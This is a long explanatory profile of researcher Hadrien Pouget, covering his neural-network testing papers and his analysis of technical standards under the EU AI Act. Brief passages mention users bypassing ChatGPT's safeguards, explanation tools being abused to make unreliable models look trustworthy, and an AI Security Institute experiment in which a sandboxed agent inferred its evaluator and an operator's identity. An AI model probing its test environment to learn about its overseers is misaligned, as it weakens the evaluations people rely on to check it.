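# Hadrien Pouget: training in AI testing and work on AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment

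## Education, research on testing AI systems, and the move to policy

Hadrien Pouget is a computer scientist and AI policy researcher, formerly an associate fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. His policy work focuses on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and on the technical standards meant to turn its broad duties into steps engineers can follow. His best-known argument, from a January 2023 article for the online publication Lawfare, is that such standards may be impossible to write well. He also co-led a 2024 paper on how the world should assess AI's risks. Before turning to policy, he published research on testing machine learning systems, where the main obstacle was that nobody knew the right answer to a new test in advance.

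Pouget studied computer science at Oxford to master's level, then worked as a research assistant in the university's computer science department. He went on to take an MPhil in technology policy at Cambridge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Hadrien Pouget* profile lists the degrees and the Oxford post. In January 2023 he was a visiting research analyst in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, and Lawfare's *Hadrien Pouget* page still gives that title. He later became an associate fellow. In March 2023 he and a Carnegie colleague, Matt Sheehan, compared European and Chinese AI rules on the podcast ChinaTalk. Welch and Schneider wrote up the conversation in *TikTok Live Show + AI’s Regulatory Future* (2023). In April, Pouget (2023) published a piece with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI.

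The Carnegie Endowment now lists Pouget as a former associate fellow but gives no departure date or later post. Outdated profiles elsewhere, such as the OECD's *Hadrien Pouget*, still describe him as working at Carnegie.

### Finding faults in image classifiers

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. One common kind, an image classifier, takes a picture and returns a label, such as "castle", with a degree of confidence. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021), presented at a software testing conference that July, introduced a new way to test such classifiers. Isaac Dunn of Oxford was the lead author, and Pouget's other co-authors were Tom Melham, also of Oxford, and Daniel Kroening, who had moved to Amazon by the time the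 paper appeared.

Testing ordinary software means running it on an input and comparing the output with the correct one. For an image classifier, if O(x) is the correct label of picture x and f(x) is the classifier's answer, a test fails, and so exposes a fault, when f(x) ≠ O(x). Developers have to train f because nobody has O in a form a computer can run. Software testers call the lack of such an O the test oracle problem. People can label new pictures by hand, but that costs too much to do for every test. Developers can also hold back some of their labelled pictures, but this only measures accuracy on pictures from the same source as the training data.

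In 2021, testers usually got around this problem by starting from a picture with a known label and changing it so little that the label must still hold. The new picture is x + p, where p is a list of small changes to the pixels whose overall size stays under a limit ε. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, testers typically capped the size of p, measured as a Euclidean distance, at 3. They then searched for a p within the limit that made the classifier err. Such a test can expose only oversensitivity to changes that people can barely see. A classifier that tells castles from palaces by the weather would pass, because no change that small can turn a clear sky cloudy. Other testers used larger changes that they had coded by hand, such as rotation, blur or artificial fog, but each of these checks only for the weakness its programmer had thought of.

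Dunn and his co-authors let an image generator supply both the picture and its label. They used BigGAN, a generator that learned by competing with a second network, whose task was to tell generated pictures from real ones. BigGAN takes some random numbers and a requested label and draws a picture to match. It does so in 18 layers, each passing a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. Early layers tend to hold large-scale properties such as the position and shape of objects, and late ones hold edges, materials and colours. A test then runs as follows:

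1. Request a picture of, say, a castle, and check that the classifier under test labels it "castle".
2. Pick a wrong label as the target, say "palace".
3. Add small amounts to the activations in the generator's first six layers, choosing by gradient (the direction in which the classifier's confidence shifts fastest towards "palace"), and redraw the picture. Repeat.
4. Stop when the classifier's confidence in "palace" beats its confidence in every other label by a set margin, and compare the picture with the original.

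If layer i of the generator computes gᵢ, the altered generator computes gᵢ + pᵢ at that layer, and the limit ε now applies to the combined size of all the pᵢ. The later layers carry the change through the whole picture, so a dog can shift across a lawn, or snow can replace grass, and the surroundings adjust to fit. Across 1,000 starting pictures, every altered version was far beyond the usual pixel limit. But in earlier experiments with human participants, about 80% of the altered pictures still showed what the original had shown. In the other 20% or so, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

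To test whether the method finds faults, the researchers trained eight classifiers, each on several hundred pictures chosen and sometimes deliberately mislabelled so that the classifier would learn a bad rule. They checked on separate pictures that it had done so. They then generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and counted by eye how many of the altered pictures revealed the bad rule.

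| Planted rule | First label changed to second | Second label changed to first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if snow, husky if grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if clear sky, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle on right, cup if on left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
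| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if leaves present, lemon if absent | 69% | 11% |

The scores varied widely, and the researchers suggested two possible explanations for the low ones. A classifier may have learned some other cue that appeared alongside the planted one, or the generator may be bad at drawing the required change. BigGAN readily removes leaves from around an orange but seldom adds them around a lemon, which would explain the scores of 69% in one direction and 11% in the other.

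The researchers put more weight on every figure being above zero, which they gave as the score of all existing methods. For methods that change pixels, the zero follows from the usual limit on the size of the changes, which is too small to put a dog's tongue out. For hand-coded changes, the zero is less certain. The easiest fault to find involved colour strength, and the paper's own survey of earlier work includes methods that alter an image's colours, so one of those might well have found it. The people judging the pictures had also planted the faults themselves, which made a change such as a cloudier sky much easier to spot. The researchers acknowledged that the judging was partly subjective and published many of the pictures for others to check.

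An ordinary tester has no such advantage. The team next applied the method to EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, without planting anything. They got at least 200 failures for every pair of labels they tried, but the failures did not reveal a rule that a person could state. The classifier evidently relied on features with no everyday name, so the tests showed that it failed without identifying the fault.

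To check whether the new tests found different faults from pixel-based tests, the researchers took tests of both kinds that had fooled EfficientNet and gave them to two other classifiers, both trained specifically to withstand small pixel changes. If both kinds exposed the same weakness, that training should have helped equally with both. Instead, the two classifiers labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel-based tests correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the new ones.

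The gap was much smaller with tests made to fool a standard ResNet50, at 36% and 32% against 25% and 22%. The researchers attributed this to the ResNet50 having the same design as the two robust classifiers. Both gaps shrink if a fifth of the new tests no longer showed their original subject, since no classifier could then be expected to score much above 80% on them. A rough correction for this raises the 27% to about 34%, leaving most of the EfficientNet gap, but cuts the ResNet50 gap to under five points. The claim that the method finds a different kind of fault therefore depends mainly on the EfficientNet result.

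An earlier paper by the same four people and Laura Hanu supports this. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu et al., 2020) measured how large a change to the generator's activations it took to mislead each classifier, with human judges voting on whether the image still showed its original subject. For coarse changes, made in the first six layers, the average was 97 for EfficientNet and 89 for the standard ResNet50, but only 33 and 29 for the two classifiers trained against pixel changes. For fine changes, made in the last six layers, the order was reversed, with averages of 24 and 7.4 for the ordinary classifiers and 141 and 102 for the robust ones. Training against pixel changes had made classifiers easier to mislead with coarse changes, which is a problem for anyone hoping to certify a system with a single robustness test.

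At the end of their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues observed that there is often little sense of what properties a trained network must have. They wrote that practical testing would increasingly need specifications, attention to the larger system around the network, and some way to get from a failure to a repair. Better test images do not provide these. In hindsight, this request seems like a step towards Pouget's later work on AI governance.

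### Ranking an agent's decisions

Pouget was lead author of the other paper, which concerns agents, programs that act step by step, as in a video game. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. This produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent may be in. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) suspected that most of those actions hardly matter, and looked for a way to identify the ones that do. His co-authors were Hana Chockler of King's College London and the company causaLens, Youcheng Sun of Queen's University Belfast, and Kroening again. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, published the paper in 2021. Pouget had done the work at Oxford but was at Cambridge by then.

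The idea comes from debugging. A programmer with a faulty program can run many tests, record which lines of code each test executes, and look for lines that run more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Several formulas turn those counts into a score. One of them, Tarantula, computes F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests that executed the line and P is the share of passing tests that did. A line that ran in nine of ten failing tests and three of ten passing ones would score 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75, and the programmer would check it before a line that scored 0.5.

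Pouget and his co-authors used states in place of lines of code. They ran the trained agent many times. Whenever it reached a new state, there was a fixed chance that a default action, usually "repeat the previous action", would replace its own choice in that state for the rest of the run. A run counted as a pass if the agent scored above a threshold, which they chose to give a reasonable balance of passes and failures. A state counts as important if runs tend to pass when the agent makes its own choice there and fail when the default replaces it. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but it does need states to recur. Because two frames of an Atari game are rarely identical, the researchers shrank each frame to a grey image of 18 by 14 pixels so that similar moments would count as one state.

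No one knows the true importance of each decision, so the ranking can't be checked against correct answers, which is another form of the oracle problem. Instead, the researchers built "pruned" agents, which choose their own actions only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They then measured how many states the agents needed to recover 90% of the original score. In the table-tennis game Pong, they needed 21% of states, compared with 79% when the states were ranked at random.

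Pong was one of the better cases. The method failed in six of the 23 Atari games (Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner and YarsRevenge), where no pruned agent reached the 90% mark. Random ranking failed in the same six and also in IceHockey, where the researchers' own ranking needed 65% of the states. The researchers attributed the failures to the large number of possible states. The test runs had missed many of them, and unseen states get the lowest rank by default. Adding more runs would help but would not scale, so the researchers recommended finding better ways to group similar states.

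Their results also show that a small share of states can account for a large share of playing time, which tempers the successes. In Pong, the 21% of states covered 42% of the agent's steps, which is still a real simplification. But in StarGunner, an agent that made its own choices in only 40% of states was doing so in 99% of its steps. The figure was above 90% in nine of the 17 games where the method worked, and in Phoenix it was higher than under random ranking (97% against 92%). Such an agent is hardly simpler to follow than the original. Using some knowledge of the game helped. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the researchers replaced the shrunken image with the coordinates of the ball and paddle, and the share of steps in which the agent had to choose for itself fell from 54% to 41%.

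It is still unclear whether these rankings help people understand an agent. Pouget and colleagues wrote that a strong claim would need a user study, which they had not done, and instead cited evidence that similar rankings help programmers find bugs. Chockler later extended the method with Mark Levin. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) argued that single decisions seldom matter much by themselves, so they ranked groups of states instead. In the games Bowling and Krull, the groups recovered most of the score with fewer states than the original method needed, but they did not always do better in other games. Levin and Chockler also left a user study for future work.

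AI testing has changed since both papers were published. Testers now spend much of their effort on general-purpose models and on agents that use tools. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks describing the tests they intend to run as their models grow more capable, according to the scientist-led *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The system being tested can also learn a good deal about the tester. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an experiment at the institute in which an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

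### The AI Act and its standards

The EU's AI Act became Pouget's main subject. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first legal framework for AI anywhere. As Pouget stressed in *Institutional Context* (2022), the Act is unprecedented but still fundamentally a piece of EU legislation, and it takes much of its structure from the EU's long-standing product safety rules. An agreement among EU lawmakers has since postponed deadlines and removed some overlaps with other regulation. Wery analysed the agreement in May 2026 in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*.

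The Act's safety requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in areas the law treats as sensitive, such as medical devices, hiring and education. Before a company may sell such a system in the EU, the system must meet a set of essential requirements, which are broadly worded legal duties. For example, the company must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, allow human oversight, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act gives no figure for how accurate a program that sorts job applications must be.

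Harmonised standards supply that detail. At the Commission's request, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write technical documents that translate the essential requirements into concrete steps. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must work out for itself what "appropriate" means for its product and then show that the product complies.

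## Whether technical standards for AI can be written

Pouget (2023) argued in *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, written when the Act was still a draft, that the standards meant to supply this detail might be impossible to write well. Words such as "appropriate" are compatible with both strict and lax rules, so the standard-writers would have to decide how much safety to demand and how much innovation to give up for it. The EU had been willing to put safety first in earlier product laws, but it had less room to do so with AI because the United States and China seemed ready to let developers go ahead before workable standards existed.

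A harmonised standard must also offer an "objectively verifiable" way to comply, so that an inspector can check a product against it. For some products, writing such a standard is laborious but requires no new science. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), Pouget gave the example of the US federal standard for children's car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature for washing the test dummy's clothes, between 71 and 82 °C.

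Pouget argued that nobody could write such a standard for a neural network, because nobody knew how to make one reliably safe or test whether it was. Neural networks learn from data in ways their developers do not foresee, and researchers discovered the networks' reliance on imperceptible pixel patterns only when someone thought to test for it. OpenAI had tried to stop its chatbot ChatGPT from producing dangerous content, but users got around the safeguards within hours of its release. A set of tests covers only the failures its writers have imagined, which was also the starting point of the 2021 testing paper.

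This leaves the standards writers with poor options. If they rely on existing tests, unsafe systems will pass. If they avoid naming tests, nobody can verify that a product complies. If they make the requirements strict enough to be safe without good tests, they will exclude many neural networks, the technology behind most recent advances. They can also wait for better tests, but then companies will have no standards to follow when the law takes effect.

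Lawmakers required human oversight and transparency in the hope that people could catch what tests missed. Pouget thought this was no more practical than testing, because an overseer needs a trustworthy account of why the system did what it did. He cited 2020 research showing that developers could abuse two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, to make untrustworthy models look reliable.

He allowed that existing tools might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses if each application had its own standard. Rules on monitoring, documentation and record-keeping would help to weed out bad systems in all uses, although they might also create false confidence. He also accepted that a rapid advance in knowledge within a few years could change his assessment.

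Pouget thought weak standards might be the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to standards bodies, where industry has large interests. He leaned towards strict standards. He argued that if a system could not meet minimum expectations, the system should change, not the expectations, even if companies had to use simpler and less powerful AI until researchers understood the newer kind.

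### Who writes a standard, and who decides without one

Pouget explained the EU's procedures in two December 2022 guides for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. Both have changed since. The current version of Pouget's *Institutional Context* lists him as an AI policy expert at the UK's AI Security Institute. Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute updated the other guide, *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), in mid-2025.

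A standard begins with a request from the Commission, which lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC usually accept, even if they doubt they can meet it. Experts from national standards bodies then write the drafts in a joint committee, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, and confidentiality rules forbid them to reveal working drafts or discussions. A draft moves on when all the experts agree or, failing that, when they reach a consensus.

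In the enquiry stage, the national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. Their comments often conflict. The drafters can compromise, reject a country's comments and risk losing its vote later, or cut the disputed passage, which may win approval for the standard but leave part of the Commission's request unmet. After a second, formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee. It brings a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the request and the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

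In 2023 Pouget expected consultants from Ernst & Young to check the standards, and thought they might repeatedly block vague drafts. The Commission has since decided to check the standards itself, though it is also the institution that most needs them on time.

Where no standard exists, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications in its place, each product must be judged individually. Some high-risk systems must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. In other cases the company assesses its own system. In both cases, market surveillance authorities, the national offices that check products already on sale, make the final decision. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). They can also remove a product that complies with the law if it proves too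 dangerous. Pouget expected such decisions to be slow, expensive and inconsistent, so that one country might accept a hiring program that its neighbour rejects.

### Other views of the problem

In an April 2023 article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Pouget argued that many of the technical choices in AI standards are also value judgements, so better tests would not settle everything. For example, the Commission had asked for standards on whether a dataset is "representative", which could be a mathematical, legal or moral question. Anyone testing for robustness must also decide which situations matter most. Pouget doubted that industry-led committees had the understanding or legitimacy to make such choices. Outsiders can take part, but they face membership fees, cannot read drafts in advance and must pay hundreds of pounds for finished standards.

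The April article was also less pessimistic than the January one. Doctors treat bodies that nobody fully understands, and their decisions involve hard value judgements, yet medicine has useful standards. Pouget's explanation was that medicine also relies on regulators, who assess new drugs before anyone can sell them, and on courts, which hear expert witnesses on whether a doctor acted reasonably. An AI standard might likewise be useful without guaranteeing safety. For instance, it could list several ways to measure bias and let the company choose.

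The comparison only partly fits the AI Act. A drug company cannot approve its own drug, but some providers of high-risk AI may assess their own systems. Gaps in a harmonised standard also matter more because of the presumption of conformity. Pouget returned to the question of how much detail to include a year later, when *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) called for a balance between legal clarity and flexibility.

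Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and regulation, responded to the Lawfare article in the month it appeared with *More Skeptical About Standards* (Bryson, 2023). Bryson praised the article but had a different worry, that standards are too often used for regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favour. Better testing would not solve this problem, because a company with enough influence in a committee can keep a good test out of the standard. Bryson still thought the EU effort would probably produce something good, and spoke highly of Sebastian Hallensleben, who led it.

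The worry about capture remains. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A complaint to the European Ombudsman on the same subject described the work as "dominated by a few large companies" and called for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. Consumers have had some say. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the European consumer body ANEC with contributing to that standard from the beginning.

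Nigel Cory put more of the blame on the process in *The EU's Approach to AI Standards Is Protectionist*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The Commission's draft request allowed about two years for standards on ten subjects. Cory called the deadline unworkable and warned that the committees would skip feedback to meet it. Cory also accused the Commission of shutting out foreign expertise. It had sidelined ETSI, the third European standards body, over accusations of non-European influence, and had passed over the experts working on AI at ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies.

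Cory was right about the deadline, but the charge of shutting out foreign expertise goes too far. CEN and CENELEC usually try to build on ISO and IEC standards, and their members include countries outside the EU, such as the UK.

Cory agreed with Pouget that nobody knows how to ensure that AI systems respect health and fundamental rights, or whether it is possible. But Pouget was prepared to keep the requirements and hold back the systems, while Cory wanted to give the committees more time and revise any requirement that was unworkable in practice.

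The European Commission expects less of a standard. Its revised request asks for standards based on assessing and reducing risk, which should reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", judged in the light of that state of the art. On this view a standard for AI can always be written, because it only has to describe the best current practice. In a 2024 brief published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues noted that standards depend on consensus among many parties and that writing one from scratch can take a long time.

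Holtman and Emborg write that such a standard could specify, for example, who must find a risk acceptable, which experts should take part, how to estimate the risk that remains, and which hazards a competent team should already know about. They do not expect numerical limits like those in food safety, where a laboratory can measure the lead in a sample and compare it with a fixed maximum. They argue that AI is too diverse for such limits and that its products have not been on the market long enough.

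A standard like this is feasible, but verifying that a company followed the steps is much easier than verifying that it reached the right answer. Two competent teams could follow the standard exactly and disagree about the same system. Pouget had also considered that the best available measures might not make a system safe enough, and concluded that such a system should not be in use. His disagreement with the Commission's approach is therefore about whether best current practice makes a neural network safe enough for high-risk work.

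### The timetable to December 2026

The dates below come mainly from Holtman and Emborg, the Digital Policy Alert database of technology rules (2026), and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that amended the AI Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC holds its first meeting on the Act |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission adopts its formal request, with delivery due by 30 April 2025 |
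| 30 April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises the request and sets a deadline of 31 August, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| Late 2025 | The first draft, on quality management, goes to public enquiry |
| 8 July 2026 | EU lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes a harmonised standard |
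| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules due to apply in areas such as hiring and education (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules due to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects in the request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the other nine: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The remaining standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. At least one of them was on sale to the public as a draft, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows.

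The new standard EN 18286 does little to answer Pouget, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared that it "changes everything". The standard covers how a company organises its work, including how it controls a system over its lifetime and what it documents. Pouget had accepted in 2023 that standards of this sort could be useful. But a company can keep perfect records of how it built a hiring program even if nobody knows how to test whether the program treats applicants fairly.

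The missed deadlines are also weak evidence for his claim, because much of the delay has ordinary causes. European standards bodies have often been late in other fields, including medical devices and radio equipment. The AI committee reported that all its projects for the Commission had reached the drafting stage only in September 2024, 16 months after the request and seven months before everything was due. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a draft go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote, according to a summary on the website Longterm Wiki. The first standard was ready by July 2026, which suggests that procedure had caused much of the delay. The Commission seems to think the whole system is too slow. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October on the Commission's proposals to speed up standard-setting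 for products in general.

There are also signs of technical difficulty. The standards on accuracy and robustness, where Pouget expected the most trouble, are among those still unfinished. In May 2025 the press reported, citing an internal timeline, that the first batch of standards would cover only part of the law's requirements. For the most advanced systems, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise, when, and who should do it.

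None of this proves that the task is impossible. Hard problems take longer even when they can be solved, and a committee may leave a gap because its members disagree about values or money. When lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, they cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, but did not explain why the standards were late. They evidently still expect the standards, since in the same law they called on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in due time. Pouget's warning that standards might not be finished in time has so far proved correct, but it is not yet clear that he was right about the reason.

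Pouget had expected that if the law took effect before the standards were ready, assessors and national authorities would have to manage alone. The Commission could have filled the gap with common specifications, but the 2026 law lists these as late too. Lawmakers instead postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which he had not foreseen. This gave companies 12 to 16 more months to sell such systems before the requirements apply. If a company already has a particular type and model on the market by then, it can generally keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

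## What AI standards should contain, and the dispute over general-purpose models

By March 2024 EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act, and its standards had to be written even if they couldn't be written well. That month Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on medical software standards, asked what good standards would need to contain. They compared AI with industries whose standards already work, such as machinery and medical devices. They feared a repeat of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, whose lack of clarity had hurt small and medium-sized firms most.

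### From physical injury to discrimination

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, and established industries have a routine for this. The company lists the ways its product could cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse, and rates each by severity and likelihood. On the three-level scale that Pouget and Zuhdi gave for physical harm, "significant" means death, serious injury or permanent impairment, "moderate" means a minor injury that needs medical treatment, and "negligible" means temporary discomfort at most. Likelihood runs from "unlikely" through "possible" (a few times in the product's life) to "very likely". Each pair of ratings leads to a cell in a grid, called a risk matrix, and the company's policy gives a response for every cell. A simple policy might look like this:

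| | Negligible | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Reduce | Do not sell | Do not sell |
| Possible | Accept | Reduce | Do not sell |
| Unlikely | Accept | Accept | Reduce |

Suppose a camera-guided robot arm could cut a factory worker badly enough to need stitches, and that this might happen a few times over the machine's life. The harm is moderate and possible, so the manufacturer has to reduce the risk. Adding a sensor that stops the arm when anyone comes near makes the accident unlikely, and the remaining risk is acceptable under the policy. If the manufacturer can't reduce the risk that much, it must show that its safeguards match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk.

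Now suppose a program that ranks job applications gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. Nobody is injured, so the harm is negligible on the same scale. The company needs a different scale, and to create one it must decide whether slightly disadvantaging 10,000 applicants is worse than excluding ten outright. Likelihood is also hard to estimate, because a bias of this kind may affect every score, and to count the cases the company must know what score each applicant deserved, which is the test oracle problem again. It is even hard to weigh the benefits against the risk, because the employer gets most of the benefits while the applicants bear the risk.

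Pouget and Zuhdi noted that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights. Courts usually decide how serious a violation is and what might justify it, and their answers vary between EU countries. Companies following the main risk management standards, including one written for AI, are supposed to document the consequences of each risk and choose criteria for accepting it, but get no real guidance on how.

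### A threshold or a judge

CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to supply that guidance because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret the law. Pouget and Zuhdi therefore suggested that the European Commission could issue guidelines or adopt common specifications that grade violations of each right by severity, and work with civil society groups to set limits on acceptable risk. For example, a program that evaluates people for jobs might need further investigation if its scores consistently differed by 20% between groups such as men and women. The threshold might be much lower for a system that controls access to medical services. Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had also proposed common specifications on fundamental rights, and a benchmarking institute to take up questions that the standards committee avoided.

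The effect of a threshold like this would depend heavily on which numbers the Commission chose to compare. Suppose men average 70 points and women 66.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The gap in averages is 5%, well within the limit. But if the employer interviews only applicants who score above 90, about 2.3% of men and 0.9% of women get an interview, so a woman's chance is less than half a man's.

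Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of Télécom Paris, a French engineering school, thought that standards should contain no such thresholds. Their 2024 paper, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, dealt with the same gap that Pouget and Zuhdi had, though it was not a reply to them. Gornet and Maxwell argued that whether someone's rights have been violated depends so much on context that only a judge can decide, so no company can certify in advance that its product respects those rights. They cited COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It was unfair to African Americans on one measure of fairness and fair on another, and many such measures can't all be satisfied at once. Choosing a measure is therefore a legal and moral decision, and setting a limit on it means deciding how much discrimination the law will tolerate.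 A company below the limit could also call its product "fair enough" and stop improving it.

Gornet and Maxwell still saw many uses for standards, such as defining the known measures of fairness so that everyone calculates them the same way, and describing how to carry out a risk assessment. In their view, standards should not specify which measure suits a given use, what score is acceptable, or how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

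This is a good argument against a pass mark, especially in a harmonised standard, where the presumption of conformity would protect any company that reached it. It is weaker against Pouget and Zuhdi's 20% figure, which would start an investigation without deciding its outcome. Gornet and Maxwell themselves wanted regulators as well as judges to decide what is acceptable, and the Commission has a stronger claim to that role than an industry committee.

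Judges also get involved late, since a hiring program may score thousands of people before anyone sues, and a rejected applicant can't see how it scored the others. Kaminski and Selbst write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act itself gives individuals no right of redress, so the applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's directive on equal treatment in employment. Meanwhile, the developer must decide whether the program is good enough to sell, and if no public body offers even a provisional limit, each company will choose its own.

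Pouget had earlier been closer to Gornet and Maxwell's view. In October 2023 he and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote *A Letter to the EU's Future AI Office*, an open letter to the body that the EU was expected to set up to help carry out the Act. It suggested that courts were probably the best place to deal with bias in employment decisions, because they already had extensive experience of it. Another option was "ethical disclosure by default", in which a standard requires companies to publish a minimum set of measurements and lets others judge them. Gornet and Maxwell later recommended this too, citing work by Laux and colleagues.

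Five months after the letter, Pouget and Zuhdi used hiring as their example of where a threshold might help. This is compatible with the letter if the threshold only triggers a closer look. The 20% figure is still only an illustration because the Commission's common specifications are late.

### Software that engineers can check in parts

A company that has rated a risk still needs to know how much to do about it. For electronic systems and their software, the international standard IEC 61508 assigns one of four safety integrity levels according to the danger a failure would pose, and a table gives the measures required at each level. By this logic, the software that controls a car's brakes needs much stricter development and testing than the software that controls its radio. The car and medical device industries have their own versions of the standard.

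The method suits ordinary software because people build software from parts. Engineers can specify what each part should do, test it alone, and then test the parts together, up to the complete system. They can't do this with a trained network, since nobody designed its internal operations. Pouget and Zuhdi compared most machine learning systems to the human body rather than an engine. Engineers could still assign a network the highest safety integrity level, but they could only test it as a whole, so they couldn't do the checks that the level is supposed to guarantee. For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508, which dates from 2010, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems.

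More detailed AI standards have other problems. The engineering association IEEE has one on transparency with five measurable tiers, but it doesn't tie them to risk, so a company can't tell which tier its product needs. One requirement is a function that briefly explains to the user what the system has just done. Researchers still disagree about what makes such an explanation good.

To gauge how precise the Commission might want AI standards to be, Pouget and Zuhdi looked at its common specifications for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV. These set the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to record and what score is good enough. Machinery law reaches a similar level of detail through the number of its standards. Pouget and Laux counted 901 harmonised standards in force under the EU's Machinery Directive, including half a dozen for steel wire ropes.

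Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that each AI standard name the technologies and uses it covers, and that individual industries adapt the general standards. For example, an explanation of an AI system's output may be crucial when an employer rejects an applicant, but a doctor in an emergency may have no time to read one, so emergency medicine needs other safeguards. They also wanted the EU to fund AI experts for market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, because these bodies would have to make up for whatever the standards left vague. The EU's medical device law is a precedent, since it relies heavily on outside auditors and had only 17 harmonised standards when Pouget and Laux wrote.

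Vague standards do the least damage if their vagueness is explicit. In the March 2023 ChinaTalk conversation that Welch and Schneider published, Pouget said that the best standards would record what people know and make clear when people don't know enough to decide. The worst would inspire too much confidence on the basis of a few measurements.

### Models without a purpose

A risk matrix starts with a product's intended use. Pouget and Zuhdi saw three difficulties in writing standards for general-purpose AI models, the first being that these models have no particular use, or a very broad one. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a text, but people can use it to give medical advice or run a job interview, and each use has its own hazards. Developers therefore tend to look for generic problems, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, and leave much of the work to the companies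 that build products on the model.

These models are also harder to test than other AI. Their training data is too vast and varied to examine closely, similar questions can produce very different answers, and they sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. Regulators had been able to assess narrower systems without AI standards. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules, and more than half were for radiology. Most did one limited job and were trained on well-defined data, so regulators could understand them well enough to judge them.

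Finally, the Act expects companies to use "state of the art" methods to reduce risk, but nobody had agreed on what those were for general-purpose models. The safety policies that leading companies submitted to the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 took different approaches. The Commission had said that "state of the art" meant proven techniques, not the latest experiments, which left open whether any proven technique was good enough.

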